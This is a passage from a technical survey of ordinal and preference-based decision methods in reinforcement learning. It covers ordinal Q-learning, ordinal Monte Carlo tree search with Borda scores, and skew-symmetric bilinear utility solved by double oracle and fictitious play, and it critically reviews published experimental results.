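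Σₒ pₐ(o) u(o) = [(k − 1)F(a) + ½] / k

The right-hand side rises with F(a), so ranking actions by superiority is the same as ranking them by expected u.

In the earlier example with three actions, the outcomes of a, b and c together are 23.3% tier 1, 33.3% tier 2 and 43.3% tier 3. Each tier's utility is the share of outcomes in lower tiers plus half of its own share, which gives 0.117 for tier 1, 0.4 for tier 2 and 0.783 for tier 3. The expected utilities are 0.65 for a, 0.40 for b and 0.45 for c, which ranks the actions in the same order as before.

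The agent has replaced the designer's numbers with others that depend on how common each tier is among the available actions. The gap in utility between two neighbouring tiers is half the combined share of outcomes in those tiers. Here the gap is 0.283 between tiers 1 and 2 and 0.383 between tiers 2 and 3, so the ratio is far below the four to one at which b would overtake a.

This has some advantages. Utility never falls as the tier rises, so if a has a higher expected reward than b for every set of reward values that fits the order of the tiers, a can't score lower than b. Adding a tier that no action reaches doesn't affect the choice, whereas it would change the result if the agent treated tier numbers as rewards. Because every action in a state gets a single number, the agent's ranking of them can't be cyclic, so the money-pump argument against cyclic preferences doesn't apply to choices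 among a fixed set of actions.

However, how often an outcome occurs need not reflect how much it matters. Suppose 1% of outcomes are in tier 1, 50% in tier 2 and 49% in tier 3. The gap between tiers 1 and 2 is then 0.255, about half the gap between tiers 2 and 3, even if tier 1 is a disaster and the other two tiers are almost equally good. The utilities also differ between states and change as the estimates change during training. Removing an action can change them too, which is why b and c tie once a is gone.

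### Results on CartPole and Acrobot

Zap and colleagues tested the method on two tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of standard test environments. In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright, for at most 200 steps. In Acrobot, it controls the joint between the two parts of a hanging arm and must swing the free end up to a given height. The agents explored at random early in training, then relied more and more on what they had learned, with this reliance reaching its maximum halfway through.

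Each test compared an ordinal agent with two standard agents. One standard agent received the original rewards, and the other received rewards rescaled to (r − min)/100, where r is the original reward and min is the lowest possible reward. The experimenters meant the rescaling to imitate an environment whose rewards nobody had tuned. It doesn't affect the ordinal agent because it keeps the rewards in the same order.

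In the table below, the CartPole results are scores with a maximum of 200, and the Acrobot results are win rates.

| Test | Episodes | Ordinal | Ordinary, original rewards | Ordinary, changed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, CartPole | 400 | Best | Below ordinal | Well below ordinal |
| Q-learning, CartPole | 10,000 | Reaches 200 sooner | Slower than ordinal | Well below ordinal |
| Q-learning, Acrobot | 400 | Below original | Best | Same as ordinal |
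| Q-learning, Acrobot | 10,000 | About 0.3 | Similar to ordinal | Clearly below ordinal |
| DQN, CartPole | 160 | Close to 150, with faster early progress | Close to 150 | Never above 100 |
| DQN, CartPole | 1,000 | Similar | Similar | Similar |
| DQN, Acrobot | 160 | Below original | Best | Loses its advantage over ordinal |
| DQN, Acrobot | 1,000 | Close to 1.0 | Similar to ordinal | 0.6 |

Compared with an agent trained on the original rewards, the ordinal agent learned faster on CartPole and more slowly on Acrobot. With more training, the two agents usually reached a similar level. Compared with an agent trained on the changed rewards, the ordinal agent did clearly better in most of the tests. Zap and colleagues describe some of these differences as significant, but they don't name a statistical test. They also claim that the ordinal policy plays more safely, and they report that the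 ordinal agents took longer to run.

They conclude that ordinal rewards perform about as well as carefully designed numerical rewards and much better than badly designed ones. The comparison with the original rewards supports the first claim, at least for these two tasks. The second claim depends on how the changed rewards affected the ordinary agent.

### Why the changed rewards hurt the ordinary agent

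The formula (r − min)/100 makes two changes. It subtracts the lowest reward from every reward and then divides by 100.

Dividing the rewards by 100 makes every return 100 times smaller, so the best policy stays the same. If a Q-learning table starts with zeros, the agent's choices during training also stay the same, because every entry is always 100 times smaller. But if the table starts with other values, small rewards can take a long time to outweigh them. The same can happen with a neural network, because its initial outputs aren't exactly zero. The DQNs also used Adam, an optimiser whose step size depends little on the scale of the rewards, so each step causes a larger relative error when the values are small.

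Subtracting the lowest reward shifts every reward by the same amount. This can change which policy is best in a task with episodes, because adding a constant to every reward raises the returns of longer episodes by more. In a task that never ends, it raises all policies' returns equally.

In standard Acrobot, the agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal and 0 for the step that reaches it. The modified version changes these rewards to 0 and 0.01, respectively. The following table gives the results for γ = 0.9, including those for an agent that uses the tier numbers, 1 and 2, as if they were ordinary rewards.

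| What the agent maximises | Goal after 5 steps | Goal after 10 steps | Goal never reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return, original rewards (−1 and 0) | −3.44 | −6.13 | −10 |
| Return, changed rewards (0 and 0.01) | 0.0066 | 0.0039 | 0 |
| Return, tier numbers as rewards (1 and 2) | 4.75 | 6.90 | 10 |
| Discounted share of tier 2 | 0.160 | 0.059 | 0 |

The changed rewards still favour reaching the goal quickly. The original return is always 1,000 times the changed return minus 10, so the two have the same best policy. But the difference in return between 5 steps and 10 steps has shrunk from 2.69 to 0.0027. An agent that used tier numbers as rewards would try never to reach the goal, because each extra step earns at least 1. The ordinal agent avoids this mistake because it compares shares rather than totals, which is an advantage of normalising.

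The changed rewards also affect exploration. If the table starts at zero, a reward of −1 makes each action the agent has tried look worse than those it hasn't, which encourages it to try them all. With the changed rewards, every entry stays at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so the agent loses this encouragement. The ordinal agent loses it too, because until then it has seen only tier 1 and all the actions it has tried tie. This fits the results after 400 episodes, when the ordinal agent and the ordinary agent with changed rewards did equally well and both were behind the agent with the original rewards. It doesn't explain why the ordinal agent was ahead after 10,000 episodes. Starting values other than zero might explain that, but Zap and colleagues don't report which values they used.

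The standard version of CartPole gives a reward of +1 on every step, including the one on which the pole falls. With only one reward there is only one tier, so both actions would always score 0.5 and the ordinal agent couldn't learn. The changed reward would be (1 − 1)/100 = 0 on every step, so the ordinary agent couldn't learn from it either. Yet the ordinal agent reached the maximum score, and the DQN with changed rewards caught up with the others within 1,000 episodes. The experiments must therefore have used at least two different rewards, but Zap and colleagues don't explain where the second one came from.

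Their program may have given a lower reward for the step on which the pole falls. There would then be two tiers, as in the walking robot example, and all three agents would aim to delay the fall for as long as possible.

If so, the two tasks don't test what is distinctive about the superiority measure. With two tiers there is only one gap, so there are no relative sizes for the designer to get wrong. The win probability reduces to

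P(a beats b) = ½ + ½(pₐ − p_b)

where pₐ and p_b are the shares of the higher tier. The agent simply picks the action with the largest share. In Acrobot, and in CartPole with a lower reward for falling, this is also the action with the highest expected return, provided the agents make the same choices afterwards. The methods differ in how easily they learn the best policy, not in which policy they count as best.

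The results therefore show that the ordinal agent copes well with rewards on an awkward scale. This is useful, but an ordinary agent could achieve it more simply by rescaling its rewards before learning from them, for instance by dividing them by their typical size. Zap and colleagues didn't include such an agent. They also didn't change the relative sizes of three or more rewards, which would have tested their main argument more directly. Poorly chosen sizes could lead an ordinary agent to the wrong policy, and the experimenters could check whether ranking by superiority led to a better one.

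### Later work

As of October 2026, there appears to be no published replication of these experiments and no direct successor to ordinal Q-learning. Tobias Joppen, one of its three inventors, wrote a doctoral dissertation at the Technical University of Darmstadt on a framework for ordinal agents (*Ein ordinales Agentenframework*, 2022). More recent research has mostly taken other approaches. Colaço Carr and colleagues and Yu each compare their methods with earlier ones in a table, but neither table includes ordinal Q-learning.

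Yu's method is the closest of these. The agent never receives a numerical reward. It runs several trajectories from the same starting state, and at certain moments a judge compares each pair of trajectories still running and decides which one did better from that moment on. An action scores +1 for each comparison its trajectory wins, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and the average becomes its training signal. If five trajectories are running and one beats three others and loses to the fourth, its action's signal is (3 − 1)/4 = 0.5. As in ordinal Q-learning, the training signal depends only on rank.

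The main difference is that the agent in ordinal Q-learning compares tiers at single steps, while the judge in Yu's method compares everything that happens from a given moment to the end of the episode. This keeps the information about length that normalising removes. In standard CartPole, a trajectory in which the pole stays upright longer has a higher total and wins the comparison, even though every step earns the same reward.

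However, Yu points out that replacing the reward for each step with another that keeps the same order can reverse the order of the totals. For example, a trajectory with rewards of 0 and 3 has a lower total than one with rewards of 2 and 2. If the designer squares all the rewards, the totals become 9 and 8, so the first trajectory ranks higher. Squaring these rewards doesn't change the choices of an ordinal Q-learning agent, because the agent never adds them up. Ordinal Q-learning is therefore better protected against badly chosen rewards for individual steps, while Yu's method is better at judging complete episodes.

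Yu also proves that if the environment is deterministic and the agent's later choices are fixed, the training signal ranks actions in the order of their true values. In a random environment, it can favour an action that usually wins but has a lower average, like the new route to work that is faster on nine days out of ten. GRPO, a common method for training language models, can have the same problem even though it uses numerical rewards, divided by their spread within a group, instead of comparisons. It ended up with the lower-average action in all 20 of Yu's runs.

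Yu ran experiments in six environments and set the criteria for each main claim beforehand. Agents trained on comparisons did not perform detectably worse than agents trained on numerical returns at the same level of detail. Fitting a reward model to the same comparisons did no better. The agent needed only 10% of the possible comparisons if the judge compared all pairs at a few moments, rather than one random pair at every step.

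The results were weaker in harder conditions. In one test, a language model judged whether the agent met a requirement that the hand-written reward left out. The agent learned to meet it in all five runs, but it landed successfully far less often than an agent trained on perfect comparisons, because nearly all its early attempts failed and the judge could hardly tell them apart. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, training on comparisons still did worse than PPO, a standard algorithm, with numerical rewards. These findings support the view that an agent can learn a lot from an order alone, but they don't show that comparing tiers at single steps is the best way to do it.

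Other researchers use ordinal judgements to estimate numerical rewards. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) presents a way to fit a reward model to graded comparisons, which record which of two answers is better and how strong the preference is. The method places thresholds along a scale of differences in reward. A difference near zero counts as a tie, a larger one as a slight preference, and one beyond the next threshold as a stronger preference. The program learns the thresholds from the data, so a designer doesn't have to set them. This addresses the worry about arbitrary numbers that motivated ordinal Q-learning, but the method still uses expected reward as the basis for choosing.

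## Comparing actions by simulated play: rollouts and tree search

Ordinal Q-learning learns from the tier it receives at each step and loses information about how long an episode lasts. An agent with a simulator can instead try each action, play on for a while and compare the results. The simulator is a program that takes a state and an action and returns a possible next state. Each simulated continuation is called a rollout.

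### Preferences from rollouts

Fürnkranz and colleagues built their method on approximate policy iteration, which Lagoudakis and Parr introduced in 2003. In the original method, the agent starts with a random policy and a sample of states. In each state, it tries every action several times in the simulator, follows its current policy after the first move, and averages each action's returns. If one action is significantly better than all the others, the state and that action become a training example. A classifier learns from these examples to predict the best action in any state, and its predictions form the next policy. The agent repeats this until the policy stops improving.

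The original method wastes many rollouts because a state without a clear winner produces no training example. The preference-based version records a preference whenever it can tell two actions apart. Suppose there are four actions, and the best two are too close to separate but both clearly beat the other two. The original method produces no training example from this state, while the preference-based version records four preferences.

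A model then learns to rank the actions in any state. For each pair of actions, it contains a smaller model that predicts how strongly to favour one over the other. These predictions serve as votes. Each action's score is the sum of its votes against all the others, and the agent picks the highest-scoring action. This is a Borda count, except that the votes come from learned predictions and not directly from pairs of random outcomes.

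Fürnkranz and colleagues tested the method on two control tasks: balancing a pendulum on a cart for more than 1,000 steps, and driving a car out of a steep valley in fewer than 75 steps by rocking back and forth. They divided the same range of forces into 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions. As the number of actions grew, neighbouring actions became more alike and clear winners became rarer. With 3 actions in the pendulum task, the original method could use 59% of the sampled states and the preference-based version 74%. With 9 actions, the figures were 27% and 78%. The original method's best success rate fell as actions were added, but the preference-based version's stayed about the same.

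The preferences in these tests came from differences in average return, so the results show that ranking makes better use of the same rollouts, but not that counting wins is a better goal than maximising average return. Fürnkranz and colleagues also tried counting wins in preliminary experiments and found a similar pattern.

A second study, on simulated cancer treatment, compared rollouts by preference instead of average return. Each month for six months, the agent chose one of four doses of a drug that shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity. Zhao and colleagues had trained an agent on this simulation in 2009 with numerical rewards, including −60 for a patient's death. Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced these rewards with rules for ranking one course of treatment against another. A course that the patient survives beats one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives both, one course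 beats the other only if it is better on peak toxicity or final tumour size and no worse on the other measure. In all other cases, neither course wins. For each pair of doses, the program compared ten pairs of rollouts and recorded a preference if one dose won significantly more often.

On 200 new simulated patients, the learned policy had a better average rank for risk of death than any constant dose or a random choice of doses. It also balanced toxicity and tumour size better than any random mixture of the constant doses could. Fürnkranz and colleagues didn't compare it with the policy trained on numerical rewards, so the study doesn't show whether removing those rewards improved treatment.

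### Monte Carlo tree search

Approximate policy iteration simulates every action equally often, even if some are clearly bad. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) concentrates on the promising ones. It builds a tree in which the root is the current state and each branch is an action. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Selection: starting at the root, the program chooses one action after another until it reaches a state with an untried action.
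2. Expansion: it tries such an action and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. Simulation: it plays random moves from there until the game ends or the rollout reaches a length limit.
4. Backpropagation: it records the value of the last state for every action on the path it took.

During selection, the program has to divide its effort between actions that have done well and actions it has hardly tried. The usual rule, called UCT, picks the action with the highest value of

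X̄(a) + 2C √(2 ln n / n(a))

Here X̄(a) is the average result of action a, n is the number of visits to the state, and n(a) is the number of times the program has tried a there. The second term is an exploration bonus, scaled by the constant C, which is large for actions with few trials.

Researchers have called the behaviour of MCTS "cowardly" because it often avoids risks it would need to take to make progress. Joppen and Fürnkranz describe a platform game in which the agent can jump over a deadly gap or stand still. Suppose the jump reaches a state worth 0.6 with probability 0.7 and otherwise kills the agent, which is worth 0. Standing still is worth 0.5. The jump averages 0.42, so an agent that maximizes average value stands still, and it may do so on every turn. An agent that counts pairwise wins will jump, because the jump gives the better result in 70% of comparisons.

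Counting wins can also favour the safer action. In another of their examples, action a gives results of 0.1, 1 and 0.1, and action b gives 0.3, 0.35 and 0.25. Action a has the higher average, 0.4 against 0.3, but b wins two-thirds of the comparisons. An agent that counts wins chooses a risky action only when it usually beats the safer one, however large the possible reward.

### Comparing two rollouts at a time

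The first version of tree search from this group needs only to know which of two rollouts is better. Joppen, Wirth and Fürnkranz (2018), in *Preference-Based Monte Carlo Tree Search*, select two actions in each state instead of one. The program counts how often each action has beaten each other action, and computes

uᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ) + √(α ln t / (wᵢⱼ + wⱼᵢ))

where wᵢⱼ is the number of times action i has beaten action j, t is the number of comparisons so far, and α is a positive constant. This is i's win rate against j plus an exploration bonus. If uᵢⱼ is at least 0.5 for every j, action i might still beat all the others one on one. The program picks one such action and pairs it with the rival that has the highest upper estimate of its win rate against it. The search therefore looks for a Condorcet winner, not the action with the highest Borda score.

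The program selects two actions in each state it reaches, so the number of rollouts can double at each level. A path of 10 states can lead to 512 rollouts in a single iteration. The growth is slower when the program has enough evidence to select the same action twice, since it then needs only one rollout.

After each comparison, the program passes only the better rollout up to the state above. This limits each state to one comparison per iteration, but it makes the results look better than they are. If two rollouts each have a 50% chance of reaching the top tier, the better of the two reaches it 75% of the time. In a game with random events, some of an action's wins may therefore come from picking the luckier rollout.

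Joppen and colleagues tested the preference-based search on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 grid into a given order. Standard tree search received an estimate of the distance to the solution, while the preference-based search received only which of two states had the better estimate. The budget for each search ranged from 100 to 5 million simulated moves per real move. With 1,000 or fewer, both lost most games, and standard search did somewhat better. Above that, with the best settings for each, the preference-based search usually won slightly more often. It also did better with poorly chosen settings, although it improved more slowly at large budgets.

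### Ordinal tree search and O-UCB

Ordinal tree search needs only one rollout per iteration instead of a pair. It assumes that the program can place each result on an ordered scale, and it stores how often each action has led to each result, so it can compare a new rollout with all the stored ones. With ten actions, ten rollouts give a first estimate for each action, whereas comparing every pair of actions takes 45 iterations.

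The program uses the stored counts to compute each action's Borda score, B(a), and puts it in place of the average in the selection rule:

B(a) + 2C √(2 ln n / n(a))

Joppen and Fürnkranz call this rule O-UCB in their 2021 version of the paper. Suppose a state has two actions and 100 visits. Action a has a score of 0.6 from 80 trials, and b has 0.4 from 20. With C = 1/√2, the bonuses are 0.48 and 0.96, so the totals are 1.08 and 1.36 and the program tries b next. With C = 0.25, the totals are 0.77 and 0.74, so it tries a. The logarithm in the bonus rises slowly as visits accumulate, so the program never permanently stops trying any action.

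The program passes the result of each rollout, not a Borda score, up the tree. It computes Borda scores separately at each state from the results stored there, so the search never has to compare scores from different states.

However, an action's bonus shrinks as the program tries that action more, while its Borda score also depends on its rivals' results. If the program has tried one action 1,000 times and each of its rivals only five times, that action's estimated Borda score may still be badly wrong even though its bonus is small. Joppen and Fürnkranz state a theorem that the total shortfall in Borda score grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the number of choices, and they give the proof in a separate online document.

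They also tested O-UCB on a problem with a single state and four medical treatments. The results run from 0 for death to 1 for perfect health. The table gives each treatment's average result and true Borda score.

| Treatment | Result | Average | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1 with probability 0.8, otherwise 0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Very risky | 1 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
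| None | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| Mild | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.67 |

Both rules rank the treatments in the same order, so the test mainly compares how fast the algorithms learn. Over 500 choices, with the best setting for each, O-UCB reached an average result of 0.784 and standard UCB reached 0.780. Both caused 80 or more deaths. A hierarchical version of O-UCB first removes treatments that cause significantly more deaths than the best one, then compares the remaining results. At its safest setting, it caused an average of 2.4 deaths, with an average result of 0.698.

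### Results on seven video games

Joppen and Fürnkranz compared ordinal tree search with five other programs on seven games from General Video Game AI, a framework for testing game-playing agents. In *Chase*, for example, the agent must catch fleeing animals without being caught by an angry one. In *Zelda*, it must find a key and reach a door while avoiding or killing monsters. Before each move, a program could simulate 250, 500, 1,000 or 10,000 steps.

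Standard tree search needs a single number for each result, so Joppen and Fürnkranz mapped lost games to the bottom third of the range from 0 to 1, unfinished games to the middle third and won games to the top third. The score set the position within each third. A normalised version rescaled these rewards in each state by the lowest and highest seen there. MIXMAX, an earlier remedy for cowardly play, valued each action at 0.25 times its best result plus 0.75 times its average. The other two programs were preference-based tree search and YOLOBOT, a specialised agent that had won several competitions.

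The table shows each program's win rate averaged over the four budgets, as a percentage.

| Game | Ordinal | Standard | Normalised | MIXMAX | Preference-based | YOLOBOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaws | 90.6 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 55.6 | 55.0 | 40.0 |
| Chase | 60.6 | 51.9 | 51.3 | 18.8 | 35.6 | 75.0 |
| Boulderchase | 50.0 | 44.4 | 48.1 | 20.6 | 43.1 | 48.1 |
| Whackamole | 99.4 | 100 | 99.4 | 61.3 | 77.5 | 59.4 |
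| Zelda | 73.8 | 75.6 | 73.8 | 44.4 | 60.6 | 82.5 |
| Surround | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Aliens | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| All seven | 82.1 | 80.6 | 81.0 | 57.2 | 67.4 | 72.1 |

Joppen and Fürnkranz ranked the programs by win rate for each game and budget, using the score to break ties. Ordinal tree search had the best average rank, 1.9, compared with 3.0 for YOLOBOT and 3.1 for both standard and normalised tree search. Ordinal tree search was significantly better than all the other tree searches. They conclude that maximising the chance of winning a comparison works better in these games than maximising the average.

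The advantage is mostly in score, though. Of the 28 combinations of game and budget, ordinal search won more games than standard search in 7, fewer in 6 and the same number in 15. In all 15 ties, it had the higher score. In *Whackamole* with 10,000 steps, for instance, both won every game, but ordinal search scored 72.5 on average and standard search 44.4.

Ordinal search did worst against standard search in *Boulderchase* with 10,000 steps and *Zelda* with 500 steps. In both cases it won 62.5% of games, while standard search won 75%. In *Chase* with 250 steps, it won 40% while YOLOBOT won 90%. Each win rate comes from only 40 games, so a gap of 12.5 points is a difference of five games. The tree searches had an advantage over YOLOBOT because Joppen and Fürnkranz reported the best of 36 settings for each tree search in each row, while YOLOBOT had no settings to tune.

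The higher scores may come from how standard search handles small gains. In a game with a score range of 10,000 points, one extra point raises its reward by only 1/30,000, which the exploration bonus easily outweighs. Ordinal search counts the same point as a full win. The normalised version, a control that the tests of ordinal Q-learning lacked, did about as well as standard search, which suggests that rescaling rewards isn't enough to improve scores. But once playouts from a state have included both a loss and an unfinished game, the state's reward range is wide again and rescaling does little to magnify small gains.

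The 2021 paper repeats the same win rates but leaves out the normalised version, so it isn't an independent replication. Both papers measure budgets in simulated steps, which excludes the extra time that ordinal search needs to update its scores.

### Grouping outcomes into buckets

Ordinal search works best when there are few distinct results. If the rewards contain random noise, almost every result is new, and the program has to store and compare a growing list of values. In *Ordinal Bucketing for Game Trees using Dynamic Quantile Approximation*, Joppen, Strübig and Fürnkranz (2019) group the results of each action into buckets. Buckets on an ordinal scale can't be equally wide, so each is meant to hold the same number of results. The boundaries are then estimated quantiles, such as the median when there are two buckets.

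Their simplest method uses the first few distinct results as permanent boundaries. Another starts with one bucket and adds more as results arrive, up to k times the logarithm of the number of results. With k = 2, an action with 1,000 results gets about 14 buckets. To add a bucket, the program splits the fullest one at the median of the last three results it received. This needs little memory, but three unusual results in a row can put the boundary in a poor place. A third method starts with fixed boundaries and splits buckets later.

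The program treats every result in a bucket as equal to the bucket's upper limit. Suppose action a leads to each whole number from 41 to 60 equally often, with one bucket for 41 to 50 and another for 51 to 60, and action b always leads to 45. The true win probability of a over b is 0.775, but the program computes it as 1 because all of a's results count as 50 or 60, which are both above 45.

Rare disasters can go unnoticed in the same way. With 14 equally full buckets, the lowest holds about 7% of an action's results. If 1% of the results are crashes, they fall into that bucket along with ordinary poor results and count the same as the best of them.

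Joppen and colleagues tested the methods on *Zelda*, *Whackamole* and *Jaws*, allowing a fraction of a second per move. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, 1 or 10 to the rewards and played 100 games in each condition. Bucketing made no significant difference to wins, scores or the number of iterations per move. The program usually completed fewer than 4,000 iterations, which was probably too few for the time saved by bucketing to matter compared with the time spent simulating the games.

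The noise had a much larger effect on the comparison with standard search. At the highest noise level, standard search won almost no games, while ordinal search still won 60 to 90% of its games of *Jaws*. Ordinal search won less often in *Zelda*, where the noise hid the small reward for picking up the key. Standard search probably did worse because noisy averages can fall far outside the 0 to 1 range that the exploration bonus assumes, while Borda scores always stay within it.

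### Comparisons in tree search with language models

More recent tree searches use comparisons because a language model's scores are unreliable. *LLaMA-Berry* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) searches over complete solutions to mathematics problems. A language model writes a critique of a solution and then a revised version, which becomes a new node in the tree. A second model predicts which of two solutions is better. The program assumes that these preferences are transitive to fill in missing comparisons, then ranks the solutions by how many others each one beats. Each solution's score combines its position in this ranking with its win rate against neighbouring solutions in the tree.

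On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, a small Llama model solved 24.8% with a majority vote over eight answers and 47.2% with eight rounds of this search. The two setups differ in both search and scoring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Borda count. Unlike in ordinal tree search, the count here ranks individual solutions rather than the range of results that an action can lead to.

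*Agent Alpha* (2026) presents a tree search for agents that operate a computer. A model evaluates all the actions available from a state together, because scores given separately lack a common standard. It still gives each action a score between −1 and 1, and the search passes the highest value found up the tree instead of the average.

*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) applies the idea to agents that write machine-learning programs. These agents normally run each new program to measure its score, which takes time. In this paper, a model estimates the probability that the new program would beat the best one so far, and the search uses this probability in place of the score, so the agent doesn't run any new programs until its final submission.

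## Comparing whole policies instead of single actions

Ordinal Q-learning and tree search compare the actions available in one state, and their scores are meaningful only within that state. Other work compares whole policies. Each policy produces a probability distribution over outcomes, so the formula that compares two actions can also compare two policies. The agent then looks for a policy that no other policy beats.

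### Skew-symmetric bilinear utility

The general tool for such comparisons comes from decision theory. In the 1980s, Peter Fishburn developed skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility, which gives a number to each pair of outcomes instead of each single outcome. The number φ(x, y) is the strength of the preference for x over y. Swapping the pair changes the sign, so φ(x, y) = −φ(y, x). To compare two distributions p and q, the theory averages over independent draws:

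φ(p, q) = Σₓ Σ_y p(x) q(y) φ(x, y)

A positive result means that p is better, and zero means indifference. Gilbert, Zanuttini and colleagues (2016), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Skew-Symmetric Bilinear Utilities*, show that several familiar rules are special cases:

- Expected utility: φ(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The average is then the difference between the two expected utilities.
- Threshold probability: φ(x, y) is 1 if only x reaches a given threshold, −1 if only y does, and 0 otherwise. The average is the difference between the chances of reaching the threshold.
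- Probabilistic dominance: φ(x, y) is 1 if x is better, −1 if y is better, and 0 for a tie. The average is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, or twice the pairwise win probability minus 1.

The choice of φ can change whether the commuter prefers the new route, which usually saves a minute but takes an hour longer one day in ten. If φ is the number of minutes saved, the new route scores −5.1 against the old one. Under probabilistic dominance, it scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the old route always takes 40 minutes and only arriving within 45 minutes matters, the new one scores 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Counting minutes saved but capping each difference at 10 also gives 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1.

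Probabilistic dominance can produce a cycle of preferences among policies, but expected utility and threshold probability can't, because they score each policy separately and compare policies by subtracting one score from another.

### Gardner's dice

Gilbert and colleagues illustrate such a cycle with three dice named after Martin Gardner. Die A has five 4s and a 1, die B has five 3s and a 6, and die C has three 2s and three 5s. The higher roll wins.

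A beats B only when A rolls 4 and B rolls 3, which happens with probability 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36. B beats C when B rolls 6, or when B rolls 3 and C rolls 2, with total probability 1/6 + 5/12 = 21/36. C beats A when C rolls 5, or when C rolls 2 and A rolls 1, with total probability 1/2 + 1/12 = 21/36.

| Die | Mean roll | Win probability against A | Against B | Against C | Average (superiority) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
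| A | 3.5 | – | 25/36 | 15/36 | 0.56 |
| B | 3.5 | 11/36 | – | 21/36 | 0.44 |
| C | 3.5 | 21/36 | 15/36 | – | 0.50 |

An agent that maximises the expected roll is indifferent between the dice. An agent that maximises statistical superiority throws A, even though C beats A. Under probabilistic dominance, no die is best, because each one loses to another.

A random choice between the dice does better. Suppose the agent throws A with probability 3/13, B with probability 3/13 and C with probability 7/13. Its win probability against A is

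3/13 × 1/2 + 3/13 × 11/36 + 7/13 × 21/36 = 1/2

The result against B and C is also exactly one half, so no die beats the mixture, and neither does any other mixture. Each die's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two. A beats B by 25 − 11 = 14 cases in 36, while B beats C and C beats A by 6 each, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 6 : 6 : 14, or 3 : 3 : 7.

The mixture also changes the argument about paying to swap options, because an agent that holds it doesn't strictly prefer any other policy and so has no reason to pay for a swap. Once the agent has drawn a particular die, though, it would prefer a different one. No policy beats the mixture, but it doesn't beat any other policy either, and its mean roll is the same 3.5. Being unbeaten is most useful when the agent has rivals, as in a race, and its value to an agent that acts alone is less clear.

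### A game between policies

The dice are an example of a two-player game in which each player picks a policy and the first player's payoff is φ(p, q). The game is zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss, and symmetric because both players choose from the same policies. John von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees an equilibrium when the number of policies is finite. The equilibrium payoff is zero by symmetry, so each player has a mixed policy that scores at least zero against every policy. If one policy beats every other, the equilibrium puts all its weight on that policy, as Condorcet's criterion requires.

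Solving the game directly is impractical because even a small MDP has far too many deterministic policies to list. But finding the best reply to a known opponent is much easier. Suppose the opponent's policy leads to final outcome y with probability q(y). The agent gets no reward until the episode ends in some outcome x, when it gets

R(x) = Σ_y q(y) φ(x, y)

The expected reward of a policy with outcome distribution p is then φ(p, q), so the best response is the optimal policy of an ordinary MDP. Standard methods such as value iteration or Q-learning can find it. The best response can be deterministic even when the equilibrium has to be random.

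Suppose the opponent throws A two-thirds of the time and B one-third. A roll of 4 beats 7/18 of the opponent's rolls, loses to 1/18 and ties with the rest, so its reward is 6/18, or about 0.33. A roll of 5 has a reward of 0.89, and a roll of 1 has a reward of −0.89. Averaged over the faces of each die, the rewards are 0.13 for A, 0.06 for C and −0.26 for B, so the best response is to throw A.

Under probabilistic dominance, the reward for an outcome is twice its rank among the opponent's outcomes, minus 1. The opponent's outcomes fix these ranks for the whole episode, so the Bellman equation applies again, whereas the ranks in ordinal Q-learning change from state to state. In equilibrium, the agent's policy is a best response to itself, meaning that it maximises the expected rank of its outcomes among those it already produces.

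These methods assume that the final state contains everything relevant to the comparison. If the outcome is a sum of rewards, the agent has to add the running total to its state, as it does when its utility is the square root of the total. *Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria* (Gilbert, 2017) gives an example in which the agent aims to end with at least 11. It first receives 2 or 5 with equal probability. It then chooses between a gamble that gives 7 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 4, and one that gives 0 or 9 with equal probability.

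The first gamble succeeds only if the agent has 5 and then receives 7, which has probability 0.3. The second succeeds whenever it pays 9, which has probability 0.5. An agent that takes the first gamble when it has 5 and the second when it has 2 succeeds with probability 0.55. No policy that ignores the running total can match this, even if it randomises between the gambles.

### The double oracle method

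Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues (2015), in *Solving MDPs with Skew Symmetric Bilinear Utility Functions*, used best responses to solve the game without listing every policy. Their double oracle method works with a small set of policies and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the game in which both players may use only the policies in the set.
2. Find the best response to that solution among all policies, by solving an ordinary MDP.
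3. If the best response beats the solution, add it to the set and start again. Otherwise stop, because no policy beats the solution.

In the dice example, suppose the set contains only A. The best response to A is C, which joins the set. C beats A, so the solution of the game with A and C is to throw C every time. The best response to C is B. Once B joins, the solution is the mixture of 3/13, 3/13 and 7/13, and the best response to it scores zero, so the method stops.

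In this small example, the set ends up containing every policy. In a large MDP, the method would ideally stop after adding a tiny fraction of them. It must stop eventually because there are finitely many deterministic policies and each round adds a new one.

The 2016 paper identifies two drawbacks. The method has to store every policy in the final mixture, and there may be many. It also requires the transition probabilities to compute best responses, so an agent can't use it to learn from experience alone.

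### SSB Q-learning

To remove the need for a known model, Gilbert and colleagues used fictitious play, a method George Brown proposed in 1951. In each round, a player assumes that the opponent will choose according to the average of past play and picks the best response to that average. If the agent starts with B, the best response is A. After four rounds of A, A makes up more than 10/13 of the agent's throws, and C becomes the best response. The agent keeps switching between dice, but the overall frequencies approach the equilibrium.

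SSB Q-learning adapts this to an agent that plays against its own past. The agent records the share of episodes that ended in each final state rather than a list of policies, which is enough to compute the reward R(x) for the next episode. After the nth episode, the agent moves these shares 1/n of the way towards the outcome just observed. Meanwhile, it updates a table of Q-values in the usual way, with R(x) as the reward.

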